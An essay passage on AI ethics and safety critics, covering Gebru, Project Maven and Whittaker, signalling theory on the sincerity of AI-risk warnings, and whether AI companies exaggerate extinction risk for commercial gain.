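Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time, according to the title page of Buolamwini and Gebru, so she had published an embarrassing result about her own employer's product. It did her no visible harm, and she went on to co-lead Google's ethical AI team. But a company could accept this kind of criticism fairly easily, because it could fix the fault by collecting better pictures and then sell a better product.

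Buolamwini and Gebru presented the study in February 2018 at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, now called FAccT. The organisers' announcement, FAT* (2018), gives an expected attendance of more than 450 and lists the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook among the funders. According to its next call for papers, the conference sold out and accepted only 25% of submissions. This selectivity mattered more to a young researcher's career than newspaper coverage did. One of the prize-winning papers measured how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be fair, and gave an algorithm for making that trade-off. Reviewers could judge it much like any other machine learning work.

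Two of the organisers, Solon Barocas of Cornell and Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College, were assistant professors. Hardly anyone at that career stage had publicly warned about extinction.

New York University launched the AI Now Institute in November 2017 to study the social effects of AI. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, joined the faculty of the engineering school, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Crawford was also a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker ran a research group at Google. The MacArthur Foundation had supported their work on *AI Now 2017 Report* (Crawford, Whittaker and colleagues, 2017). Gershgorn wrote in *The field of AI research is about to get way bigger* (2017) that there was almost no academic or corporate research on AI's social effects. This was an exaggeration, since a workshop on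 fairness in machine learning had been running for about four years. But the field did gain an institute and a major conference within a few months.

AI safety had a harder start than fairness research, mainly because researchers had to accept a forecast before they could see why the work mattered. Fairness researchers could point to errors that anyone could check, such as a program misreading a photograph. They could also look for jobs and allies in law and the social sciences, where people were not embarrassed by the AI winters.

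Famous computer scientists were willing to join in criticising present harms. In January 2019 Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, also at MIT, reported that Amazon's face recognition product made more mistakes on women and darker-skinned people. Two Amazon executives replied that the study misrepresented what the product could do, according to MIT Technology Review. In April, 26 researchers defended the study and asked Amazon to stop selling the product to police departments. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, employees of Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, as The Star (2019) reported. By his own account, Bengio was still ignoring the risk of catastrophe that year. Face recognition depends on the deep learning he had helped to develop, but he could object to one use of it without doubting his life's work. The signatories from Google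 and Microsoft were criticising a competitor.

### Project Maven

Google employees took a bigger risk when they objected to Google. In September 2017 the company won a contract, through an intermediary, to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Many employees first heard of it the following February. By 4 April 2018 more than 3,100 of them, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest, as Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out*. In May Gizmodo (2018) reported that nearly 4,000 had signed and about a dozen people were resigning. One of them had realised they could no longer recommend working at Google in good faith.

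The protest worked. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. By then more than 700 academics had signed their own letter. Google had played down the contract as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Google's account is milder. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) described a limited contract for identifying objects in low-resolution video and said "saving lives was the overarching intent". She said Google would honour the contract but seek no further work on Maven. The same day, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. A spokesperson had earlier said the software only flagged images for people to review.

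The people who resigned, about 0.3% of those who had signed, gave up well-paid jobs by choice. Neither Gizmodo nor The Intercept mentions Google dismissing anyone for signing, and it would have been hard to punish 4,000 people at once. The objectors also had the support of much of their profession, as the academics' letter shows. A student who warned of extinction in 2013 lacked both the numbers and the professional support.

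Google's concession did not last. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company removed its weapons pledge from its public website in February 2025. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and stood by the agreement despite a letter with about a thousand signatures. Laura Nolan, a former employee who had resigned over Maven, told the magazine that Google had learned from the protest and closed many of its internal mailing lists. She also thought layoffs had reduced employees' influence.

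### Meredith Whittaker

Whittaker was one of Maven's most outspoken critics inside Google. In November 2018 she helped organise a walkout of some 20,000 employees over the company's handling of sexual harassment. In an internal letter the following April, she and another organiser, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them (Kowitt, 2019, *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*).

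Google had just disbanded a new council on AI ethics after employees objected to one of its members, the president of a conservative think tank. Whittaker wrote that managers then told her that her role would change dramatically and that, to stay, she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, including at AI Now. A Google spokesperson denied any retaliation and said that the company prohibited it, investigated all allegations and often gave people new assignments.

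Whittaker left in July 2019. Wired counted her as the fourth of the walkout's seven organisers to resign.

If Google did retaliate against Whittaker, it may have been for her organising rather than for what she said about AI. Stapleton, who was also an organiser but worked in marketing at YouTube, wrote that two months after the walkout her managers told her she would be demoted. Management had reason to worry about organising, since only 74% of employees in a company survey expressed confidence in their leaders, down 18 percentage points from a year earlier. According to Fortune, Google regarded the activists as a small but vocal group. Whittaker had a university post to go to, which many organisers would not have had.

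Google's dispute with its activists grew worse in November 2019, when the company dismissed several employees for what it described as breaches of data security. Their supporters called the dismissals "illegal retaliation", according to Fortune (2019). A year later the US National Labor Relations Board accused Google of using "terminations and intimidation in order to quell workplace activism", as Fortune (2020) reported, though there was not yet a ruling.

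### Timnit Gebru

In 2020 Gebru wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several Google colleagues and Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. The paper was about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises a draft, in which Gebru and her co-authors argued that training such models uses a great deal of energy and money, and that nobody can check so much text for racism and abuse. They also thought the models were drawing effort away from research that might achieve real understanding, and that fluent text makes it easy to deceive people. None of these concerns was about extinction, but Google used one of these models, BERT, in its search engine.

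Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reprints both sides' emails. Gebru told colleagues that she had informed the publicity and policy staff before writing the paper, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. Two months later, a manager called her to a meeting with a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper by 27 November. She could hear the objections only if her own manager read them to her from a confidential document, and nobody would tell her who had written them.

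Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, gave staff a different account. He said that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for a review. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored research on making language models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru demanded the names of everyone he had consulted and said she would leave otherwise, so Google accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday. Google cut off her email account before she got back, and on 2 December she announced that the company had forced her out.

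Dean's criticism of the paper is not very convincing. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the research on efficiency and bias, though it argued that such efforts were not enough. But Google and Gebru had other disputes. In the same email, Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference, and Google reportedly considered this inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. She also mentioned an earlier dispute in which her lawyers had threatened to sue. Google might have wanted her to leave even if she had written about something else.

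Bender's experience helps to separate the effect of the paper from the effect of the employer. She had made the same criticisms as her Google co-authors and discussed them openly with MIT Technology Review, but asked it not to name those co-authors for fear of repercussions. Bender had tenure, and said the affair was "underscoring the value of academic freedom".

Gebru lost her job but apparently kept the respect of her peers. Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter supporting her.

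### Two groups of critics

People who warned of present harms and people who warned of extinction often resented each other. In a 2016 New York Times essay, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", Crawford argued that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, while software was already harming people who faced discrimination. Others complained that talk of extinction drew money and press attention away from such harm. David Krueger thinks the rift began around this time, as more researchers came to see extinction as a distraction. He considers that view mistaken, because work on one danger need not take away from work on the other.

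The complaint about money is plausible but hard to check for the 2010s. There seems to be no total for fairness funding to compare with the estimates for AI safety, since the money came from universities, foundations and the companies themselves. *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), from CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, makes the complaint about the present. It responds to a talk in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic argued that progress on any of AI's harms helps with the rest. It replies that billionaires who benefit from AI are paying for work on extinction, while government cuts hit the institutions that study AI's effects on society.

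CNTR welcomes a new programme in which ten foundations will spend $500 million over five years. That comes to $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety and related work in 2025.

Those who feared extinction felt that their colleagues dismissed them as cranks, as Krueger's labmates and conference acquaintances had dismissed Krueger. Both groups could be right, because a few rich donors took extinction very seriously while much of the profession did not. Fairness researchers needed such donors less, since they could publish at a respected conference and apply for ordinary university posts.

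The groups also overlapped more than the quarrel suggests. Stuart Russell campaigned against autonomous weapons, Elon Musk's grants supported research on weapons and unemployment, and AI Now listed safety among its four subjects.

### Peers and employers

Warning about extinction lowered a researcher's standing because it sounded speculative, while warning about biased software did not and could even raise it. But warning about biased software meant criticising something a company was selling, and the critic's own managers might be the people selling it. Naming a product did not always cause trouble, as Gebru's time at Microsoft and the letter to Amazon show. The people who risked their jobs were employees who objected to something their own company cared about, especially if they organised others.

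Jeff Dean dealt with both kinds of criticism. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which used an imaginary cleaning robot as an example, thanked him among others. Four years later, he and another manager ruled against Gebru's paper, which was about the technology in Google's search engine.

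## How much does the cost of a warning tell us about sincerity?

David Krueger put up with ridicule, and several Google employees gave up their jobs. Their willingness to do so suggests that they meant what they said. Whether they formed their beliefs well and whether those beliefs are true are separate questions. Huw Price's bet on cold fusion was presumably sincere, but it seems to have been wrong. Someone can also repeat a true warning only because they benefit from doing so.

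What a speaker stood to gain or lose by giving a warning is evidence about whether they believed it, because it affects how likely they would have been to give the warning without believing it. It is also evidence about how the belief formed, since people drift towards beliefs that suit them. It is much weaker evidence about whether a future machine would escape human control.

### Talk that costs nothing

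Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so that people who do not believe it can make it as easily as people who do. Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a company with a demanding job for an able person and an easier one for a less able person. Only Sally, the applicant, knows how able she is. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the company can find out by asking her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can easily monitor her work, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the company learns nothing by asking.

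People who warn about AI usually share some but not all of their listeners' interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes such cases. Suppose a danger is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. A researcher knows the value and wants the government to think it is 0.1 higher, perhaps because alarm brings in grants. If the government believes exact figures, the researcher will add 0.1. If it subtracts 0.1 to compensate, the researcher will add 0.2, and exact figures soon become useless.

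Rough categories can still keep a researcher honest. Suppose the government takes "low" to mean a danger below 0.3 and "high" to mean anything above, and assumes the middle of the range in each case, 0.15 or 0.65. A researcher who knows that the danger is 0.2 wants the government to believe 0.3, a bias of 0.1. Because 0.3 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, the researcher honestly says "low". With this bias, no finer set of categories would keep the researcher honest, and with a bias of 0.25 or more, even two categories would fail to do so.

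A listener who knows that a speaker benefits from alarm may still learn that the speaker considers the danger serious, but shouldn't give much weight to whether the speaker puts it at 10% or 20%. This reasoning assumes that people lie whenever they benefit from it. Farrell and Rabin remark that real people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, so showing that someone had a reason to exaggerate does not show that they did.

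### When a cost is informative

A costly signal is an act that is more expensive for someone who doesn't hold a belief than for someone who does. The idea comes from Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, where the hidden fact is a worker's ability. Suppose that able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1. Each unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker only ½, because studying comes more easily. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers will not bother with education if

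1 > 2 − y

and able workers will get it if

2 − y/2 > 1

Both conditions hold whenever y is between 1 and 2. The employer can then tell the workers apart by their education, even if they learned nothing useful. But if education cost everyone the same, both kinds of worker would make the same choice, and the employer could learn nothing from a degree, however expensive it was.

A professor's contempt is about as unpleasant for a student who doesn't believe a warning as for one who does, which is a problem for the simple argument that costly warnings are sincere. The two students differ mainly in what they gain by speaking. A believer may hope to prevent a catastrophe and may find it painful to keep quiet, a psychological cost that Spence counts along with money. A disbeliever gets neither benefit, so even mild ridicule should be enough to put them off. But once a warning can also bring a grant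 or a job, the disbeliever has a reason to speak too.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) compared the effects of a high signalling cost and an unequal one in an experiment with 196 students in Budapest. Some players had a hidden quality, high or low, and each sent one of two symbols to another player to try to win 1,200 forints. The other player wanted to reward only high-quality senders. When both symbols cost the same, 49% of the signals matched the sender's quality, which is no better than chance. When one symbol cost every sender 1,500 forints more than the other, 56% did. When the extra cost was 1,500 forints for low-quality senders but only 200 for high-quality ones, 71% did.

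It made no significant difference whether high-quality senders paid 100 forints for their symbol, used it for free or received 100 forints for using it. An honest signal therefore doesn't have to harm its sender. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, criticise biologists for long believing otherwise about animals. Even with the unequal costs, the players made the right decision only 58% of the time, though they had 20 rounds to learn a game much simpler than a scientific controversy.

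### Hiding a belief

Signals are only part of the evidence, because many people who hold a belief never express it. The economist Timur Kuran studied this in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition of preference falsification, which is choosing to convey a preference that differs from the one you would express without social pressure. Kuran applies the idea to beliefs as well as wishes. When many people falsify their views at once, the result can be pluralistic ignorance.

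In a New Republic review of Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains Kuran's account, in which people weigh what they really want, the damage that saying so would do to their reputation, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. Kuran told Yascha Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, that an intellectual may hide a view for fear of ridicule, and that some people are braver than others. The few who voice a view while it is unpopular are therefore unlikely to be typical of those who hold it.

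The pressure to hide one's views can also change direction. Kuran's example is Turkey, where resentment at the state's control of religion helped bring to power a populist movement, which then made other people hide their views. If worrying about AI became respectable, some doubters might keep quiet or claim to be worried.

### An illustrative calculation

Invented numbers can show how much difference this makes. Suppose a field has 2,000 researchers, 200 of whom are privately worried about AI. In one period, warning about AI hurts a researcher's career, so only 10% of the worried researchers speak, along with 0.5% of the rest, who do so for other reasons. In a later period, people reward warnings, and 60% of the worried researchers and 15% of the rest speak.

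| | Costly period | Rewarded period |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researchers who speak | 20 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Other researchers who speak | 9 of 1,800 | 270 of 1,800 |
| Likelihood ratio of speaking | 20 | 4 |
| Probability that a speaker is worried | 20/29 ≈ 69% | 120/390 ≈ 31% |
| Probability that a silent researcher is worried | 180/1,971 ≈ 9% | 80/1,610 ≈ 5% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a researcher is worried, and the evidence is that they speak. In the costly period the ratio is 10% divided by 0.5%, or 20. To turn the ratio into a probability, one also needs to know how common worry is. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, also uses to describe how a listener should interpret a signal:

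P(worried, given speaks) = (0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.005) ≈ 0.69

A warning is much better evidence of sincerity if it was given when warnings hurt careers than if it was given when they were rewarded. But a warning from the rewarded period still raises the probability that the speaker is worried from 10% to 31%, and six times as many worried people speak then as in the earlier period. Someone who dismissed every warning from the rewarded period because the speakers had something to gain would ignore 120 people who meant it.

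Silence is less informative than speech in both periods. In the period when warnings hurt careers, a researcher who says nothing has a 9% probability of being worried, barely below the 10% we started with, because almost everyone is silent, including nine in ten of the worried. In the period when warnings were rewarded, the probability falls to 5%, because a worried researcher has more reason to speak.

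These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only 1% of researchers were worried, the probability that a speaker in the costly period was worried would be about 17%, even though the likelihood ratio would still be 20. If harsher ridicule halved the number of speakers in both groups, warnings would be more costly but no better as evidence, because the ratio would stay at 20 and the 69% would not change.

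### Four awkward speakers

The calculation assumes that all researchers have the same amount to lose. An outsider with no academic standing has none to lose, so risking colleagues' ridicule doesn't show that they believe what they say. They may even be speaking to a different audience that rewards alarm, as the Singularity Institute's writers were. The outsider may still be sincere, but a listener has to look for something else the outsider gave up, such as a better-paid career, or rely on other evidence.

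A contrarian has standing to lose but enjoys risking it. Sunstein complains that Kuran pays too little attention to people who like defying convention and regard damage to their reputation as a benefit. In Spence's terms, the psychological cost of speaking is negative for them. Suppose the nine unworried people who speak in the costly period are contrarians. If there were 18 of them instead, the probability that a speaker was worried would fall from 69% to 53%. A small change in the number of contrarians has a large effect on this probability because so few others are speaking.

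Many contrarians believe what they say, at least when they say it, but they may have adopted the belief because it was unpopular. One way to check is to see what they do once everyone else agrees with them. A contrarian may then find a reason to change sides, whereas someone who followed the evidence should welcome the agreement.

A believer who joined the field because it pays is as easy to misjudge as a contrarian. In the example, 100 of the 120 worried people who speak when warnings are rewarded would have stayed silent when warnings were penalized. If a critic asked whether they would have spoken without the reward, the honest answer would be no, even though they are worried. Pay can explain why someone took a job or spoke in public without explaining why they hold the belief.

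Sincerity is hardest to judge when a person's beliefs have changed to suit their job. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020) describes an experiment in which people took an intelligence test and then bet on how well they had done, so they lost money if they misreported their beliefs. Those who learned that they could earn money by persuading others of their ability became more confident of it. Their confidence also made them more persuasive, so people in this position have something to gain from deceiving themselves first.

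*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found a similar effect at international debating competitions. The organisers assigned sides at random, yet debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their side and became more confident in its position. The effect persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments, and even when the researchers increased the reward for accurate answers tenfold. It was smaller than in laboratory studies, and nobody knows how well it carries over from a debate to a career, but a researcher may spend years arguing for one position among colleagues who also depend on it.

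Self-persuasion can make a field look more sincere without making it more reliable. Suppose that in the rewarded period another 200 of the 2,000 researchers become worried only because worry suits their jobs. Of the 400 who are now worried, 60%, or 240, speak. Of the other 1,600, 15% speak, which is also 240. The probability that a speaker is worried has risen from 31% to 50%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

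The same thing can happen to someone whose job depends on AI being safe. Bengio thinks his own career once made the danger hard to accept, and says biases probably still affect his thinking now that he warns about it.

### Better tests

A dated record of someone making the same claim before anyone was rewarded for it is usually more informative than an estimate of what the claim cost them. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can change, from fixed attributes such as age, which he calls indices. A statement from 2008 is now more like an index, because nobody can go back and make one. In the example, someone who spoke in the costly period had a 69% chance of being worried at the time, regardless of how well the field pays them today.

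Memories are a poor substitute for such a record. Sunstein quotes a Hungarian who said, a year after the revolution, that one could no longer find a Communist anywhere. Researchers who were indifferent to AI risk in 2013 may similarly remember always being concerned. The old claim also has to match the new one, since someone who once said that advanced AI deserved some thought did not predict a catastrophe within five years.

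Even a genuine record shows only what the person believed at the time. They may have changed their mind since and kept quiet to protect their salary. They may also have expected a reward when they gave the warning. Kuran says that a journalist who notices private opinion shifting can build a reputation by starting the public change. But this is risky. He also thinks that people who objected early to pandemic school closures got no credit when many others later came to agree with them.

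Statements against the speaker's interest are useful evidence at any time. Farrell and Rabin observe that listeners assess a claim by asking, for example, "Why would she want me to think that?" If a worker wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the company cannot rely on her word that she is capable, but it has little reason to doubt her if she says she isn't. By the same reasoning, safety researchers are more believable when they tell donors that the danger is smaller than the donors think, and employees are more believable when they say their company's product is unsafe.

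A speaker's interest isn't always obvious, though. A salesman may admit a small fault so that customers believe him about something larger. Seth Baum saw that an AI company might gain from either denying the risk or expressing concern about it. An observer should therefore work out the speaker's interest before hearing the statement, because someone who does so afterwards can make almost any statement look selfish or brave.

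Conduct can also support a warning. People are more likely to install solar panels if those who recommend them have installed their own, according to research cited in *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy*. A researcher who says that AI may kill everyone, and then turns down a well-paid job making it more powerful, has done something that would make little sense if they didn't believe the warning.

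The same belief can lead to opposite conduct. One person who fears AGI may refuse to work for an AI company, while another may join one because they expect less careful people to build AGI otherwise. An observer who assumes that a sincere person would refuse or resign will misjudge the second person. But if any conduct counts as consistent with the belief, there is no way to test sincerity. It helps to compare what people said they would do with what they did when it became inconvenient.

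Sacrifices may also show commitment to a group rather than belief in its doctrines. Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, point out that a church collection could help identify committed members even if nobody in the congregation was a believer. A pay cut to join a safety organisation might similarly show that someone values its members' company and approval. Publicity adds to the uncertainty. *Virtue Discounting* suggests that observers attribute a good deed less to virtue when the person does it where others can see. They have some reason to do so, but a sacrifice can only reassure people who know about it.

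Comparing private with public statements can reveal exaggeration as well as fear, since someone who is less worried in private may be overstating the danger in public. Econlib also describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, in which 88% said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did to succeed socially or academically. The figure comes from the researchers' own account of their study, but it shows why a person's public statements alone may not be enough to show what they believe.

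Private statements have audiences too. An employee of a safety organisation may sound more worried over dinner with colleagues than in a newspaper, and could be falsifying their views in either place. Whoever leaks messages selects them for a purpose. Sunstein also doubts that private statements are always truer, because people may say in public what they believe after careful thought. A researcher, for example, might leave out in public a fear that they felt at night and could not defend the next morning.

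People who have persuaded themselves can pass all of these tests of sincerity. Their private and public statements agree, they may make real sacrifices, and they will have a long record if the self-persuasion began early enough. To find out whether they formed their beliefs well, a listener has to ask whether they have heard the best opposing arguments, what evidence would change their minds, and whether they have ever changed them in an inconvenient direction.

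### From sincerity to truth

Most people can't assess the technical arguments about AI themselves, so they have to rely partly on experts. Incentives can affect a reasonable person's estimate of the danger mainly through this reliance. Experts' warnings are evidence if experts would mostly warn when the danger was real and mostly stay quiet when it wasn't. But if they would warn in either case because they were paid to, the likelihood ratio is 1, and their warnings shouldn't change a listener's estimate.

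Discovering that a warning is worthless removes one reason to believe AI is dangerous, without giving any reason to believe it is safe. The same applies to reassurance from people who profit from AI. A listener who finds out that both sides are repeating what suits them has learned not to put much weight on either side's confidence, but still knows as little about AI as before.

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Its website says, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, that whether executives can raise money by discussing danger tells us a little about how far to trust them, but not much about the danger itself. Assessing the danger requires asking, for example, whether anyone can build an AI that would stay friendly after surpassing human intelligence.

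The book obviously benefits from moving the discussion to its arguments, but it is right to do so. Its authors also stress, on the same page, that they and others gave warnings years before the present AI companies existed, when they had no corporate incentive to do so. That is relevant to whether they were sincere, but it doesn't help settle whether they, or Norbert Wiener before them, were right.

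## Did AI companies invent the danger to sell their products?

The companies that build the most advanced AI now warn about it more prominently than almost anyone else, and many people take the warnings for advertising. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that sceptics see talk of a threat to humanity as part of a push to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. OpenAI faced an early version of this accusation in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model for fear that people would misuse it. Some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

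### The case against the companies

In 2015, Andrew Ng compared fear of evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a later Halloween letter in The Batch, he asked why some well-informed people disagreed with him. Part of his answer was that they had something to gain. He wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers to attract investors, because a technology that can destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". Companies that train large models had pressed governments to burden their competitors, including developers who release models for anyone to download. Frightening people, he argued, is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company present its own product as the safe one. He also suspected that some people wanted regulation because they hoped to sell compliance services.

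Ng thought people could slide into alarmism without planning to. Someone makes a mild remark about danger, is praised for it and makes a stronger one, and eventually feels bound to stay consistent with what they have said. Such a person would be sincere, so here Ng was describing bias rather than lying. He named no company that had raised money through fear, and he admitted that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He also declared his own interest as a strong supporter of open-source AI, which strict rules on large models could threaten.

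On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside AI companies, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. He argued that the costs are fixed, which puts small companies at a disadvantage. If complying cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue would spend all of it.

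The strength of this argument depends on whom the rules cover. A law that covered only the largest developers would spare start-ups. But safety advocates worry about the gap it would leave, because people can download a small model and customise it until few safeguards remain.

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for a slowdown that September. A leader who slows down alone loses the lead, but keeps it if everyone slows down together. Karpf granted, at least for the sake of argument, that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still didn't want him to set the pace.

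### Which came first

Ng, Sacks and Karpf accuse companies of exploiting the danger, which companies could do no matter who first raised it. The cruder claim, that chief executives made the danger up, is common enough that Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, wrote a reply to it in 2026. In 2009 she stayed for a few months with people who worried about AI. She remembers about twenty of them in the South Bay, near Silicon Valley, and many more who commented on blogs about the subject. She was not very convinced and argued with them a lot. Shane Legg and his partners founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI and Anthropic followed in 2015 and 2021.

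Grace belongs to the community she is defending, and she was writing 17 years later. But published sources support her account, from Norbert Wiener's warning in 1960 to the AAAI panel's scepticism about such fears in 2009.

Fear of dangerous AI came before the companies and helped create some of them. DeepMind found an early investor through the Singularity Institute's circle, and OpenAI's recruiters promised candidates that it would avoid endangering people. This dismayed some of the people who had warned first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recall in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders* telling Sam Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also recall advising Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against his push to make AI systems larger.

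A company can still make use of an idea it did not invent. Burglar-alarm companies, for example, have a strong incentive to talk about burglary. AI companies are in a more unusual position because they warn about the product they sell.

### Four leaders, before and after

Legg's views seem to have changed least. His forecast of human-level AI by 2028 and the warning in his thesis both came before DeepMind, and he told TIME in 2023 that he stood by the forecast. He also gave a 70% chance that he and others would have worked out by 2028 how to make such systems behave as their makers intend. That opinion is convenient for someone whose company is building AGI, but Legg gave a technical reason for it. He said later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values. Without a comparable estimate from before 2010, nobody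 can tell whether he became more optimistic as his company grew.

Altman's emphasis has varied more. In 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, he testified to Congress. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as areas of concern but left out extinction. If he had been using extinction as a sales pitch, he would probably have mentioned it to Congress. The omission is also less sinister than it sounds, because he told the same hearing that if the technology went wrong, it could go quite wrong. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.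 He seems to have adjusted his emphasis to his listeners while continuing to say in some settings that the danger was extreme. In November 2026 he and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence.

Before Amodei had a company, his public record was more safety research than warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, the year of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which deliberately avoided extreme scenarios. He says the question of "whether to work in the field at all" troubled him at the time. He stayed and helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. The journalist Karen Hao reports that he argued inside OpenAI for making language models larger as fast as possible, though without releasing them immediately. In 2025, as head of Anthropic, he put the chance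 that AI's future would go "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Swenson (2026) in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

Amodei's warnings therefore became blunter after he had something to sell. The timing fits both a critic's explanation, that Anthropic's valuation influenced him, and a defender's, that the technology improved enormously over the same nine years.

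Musk is the best example of Ng's point about playing the saviour. In April 2023 he told Fox News that AI could lead to "civilization destruction", and announced in the same interview that he would build a rival to ChatGPT, which he said would be safer because it would seek the truth. But he had already compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014, when he had no AI company, and was mostly ridiculed for it. His warnings are more consistent with each other than with his conduct, since he has twice responded to the danger by helping to start another company to build AI.

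### Where interest shows

Self-interest is easier to see in the companies' policy proposals than in their forecasts. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes an AI safety bill Anthropic put forward in October 2026 that would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. Companies usually prefer one national rule to fifty different ones. Anthropic replied that it had opposed overriding the states only in the absence of rigorous federal rules, and one of its senior policy officials retracted parts of the bill. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, called OpenAI's proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. OpenAI said it had engaged with both parties and with statehouses across the country.

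In late September, Amodei attended a gathering with President Trump without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. Anthropic says it briefed the government once its reviews were complete, but one official accused it of "hiding the ball".

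If Anthropic simply wanted people to think its models were frighteningly powerful, it had no reason to wait. But general warnings about AI may make a product seem impressive, while a specific incident embarrasses the company responsible. Willingness to disclose such incidents may therefore help distinguish candour from marketing. A company that used danger only as advertising would talk freely about what AI might do in the future but would be reluctant to discuss what its own models had recently done.

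The warnings have worked badly as advertising to voters and politicians. Lawmakers of both parties told Curi that they were tired of hearing executives alternate between promising prosperity and predicting doom. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary", and most Americans in a recent poll considered AI bad for society. Investors, however, may hear the same warnings as a promise of power. Yet Anthropic's pitch to them, as Karpf describes it, included a potential market of $30 trillion, which is attractive enough without any mention of extinction.

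According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks proposed a simpler test in September 2026 when he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone gives the lead to the competitors who worry least about the danger. That is reasonable, but an executive who had no intention of slowing down could say the same, so what companies do voluntarily is more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic has pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That is a real sacrifice in a close race, but a small one given the danger he describes. OpenAI also said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It said this after Florida had asked a judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight, so it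 may have been trying to influence the court.

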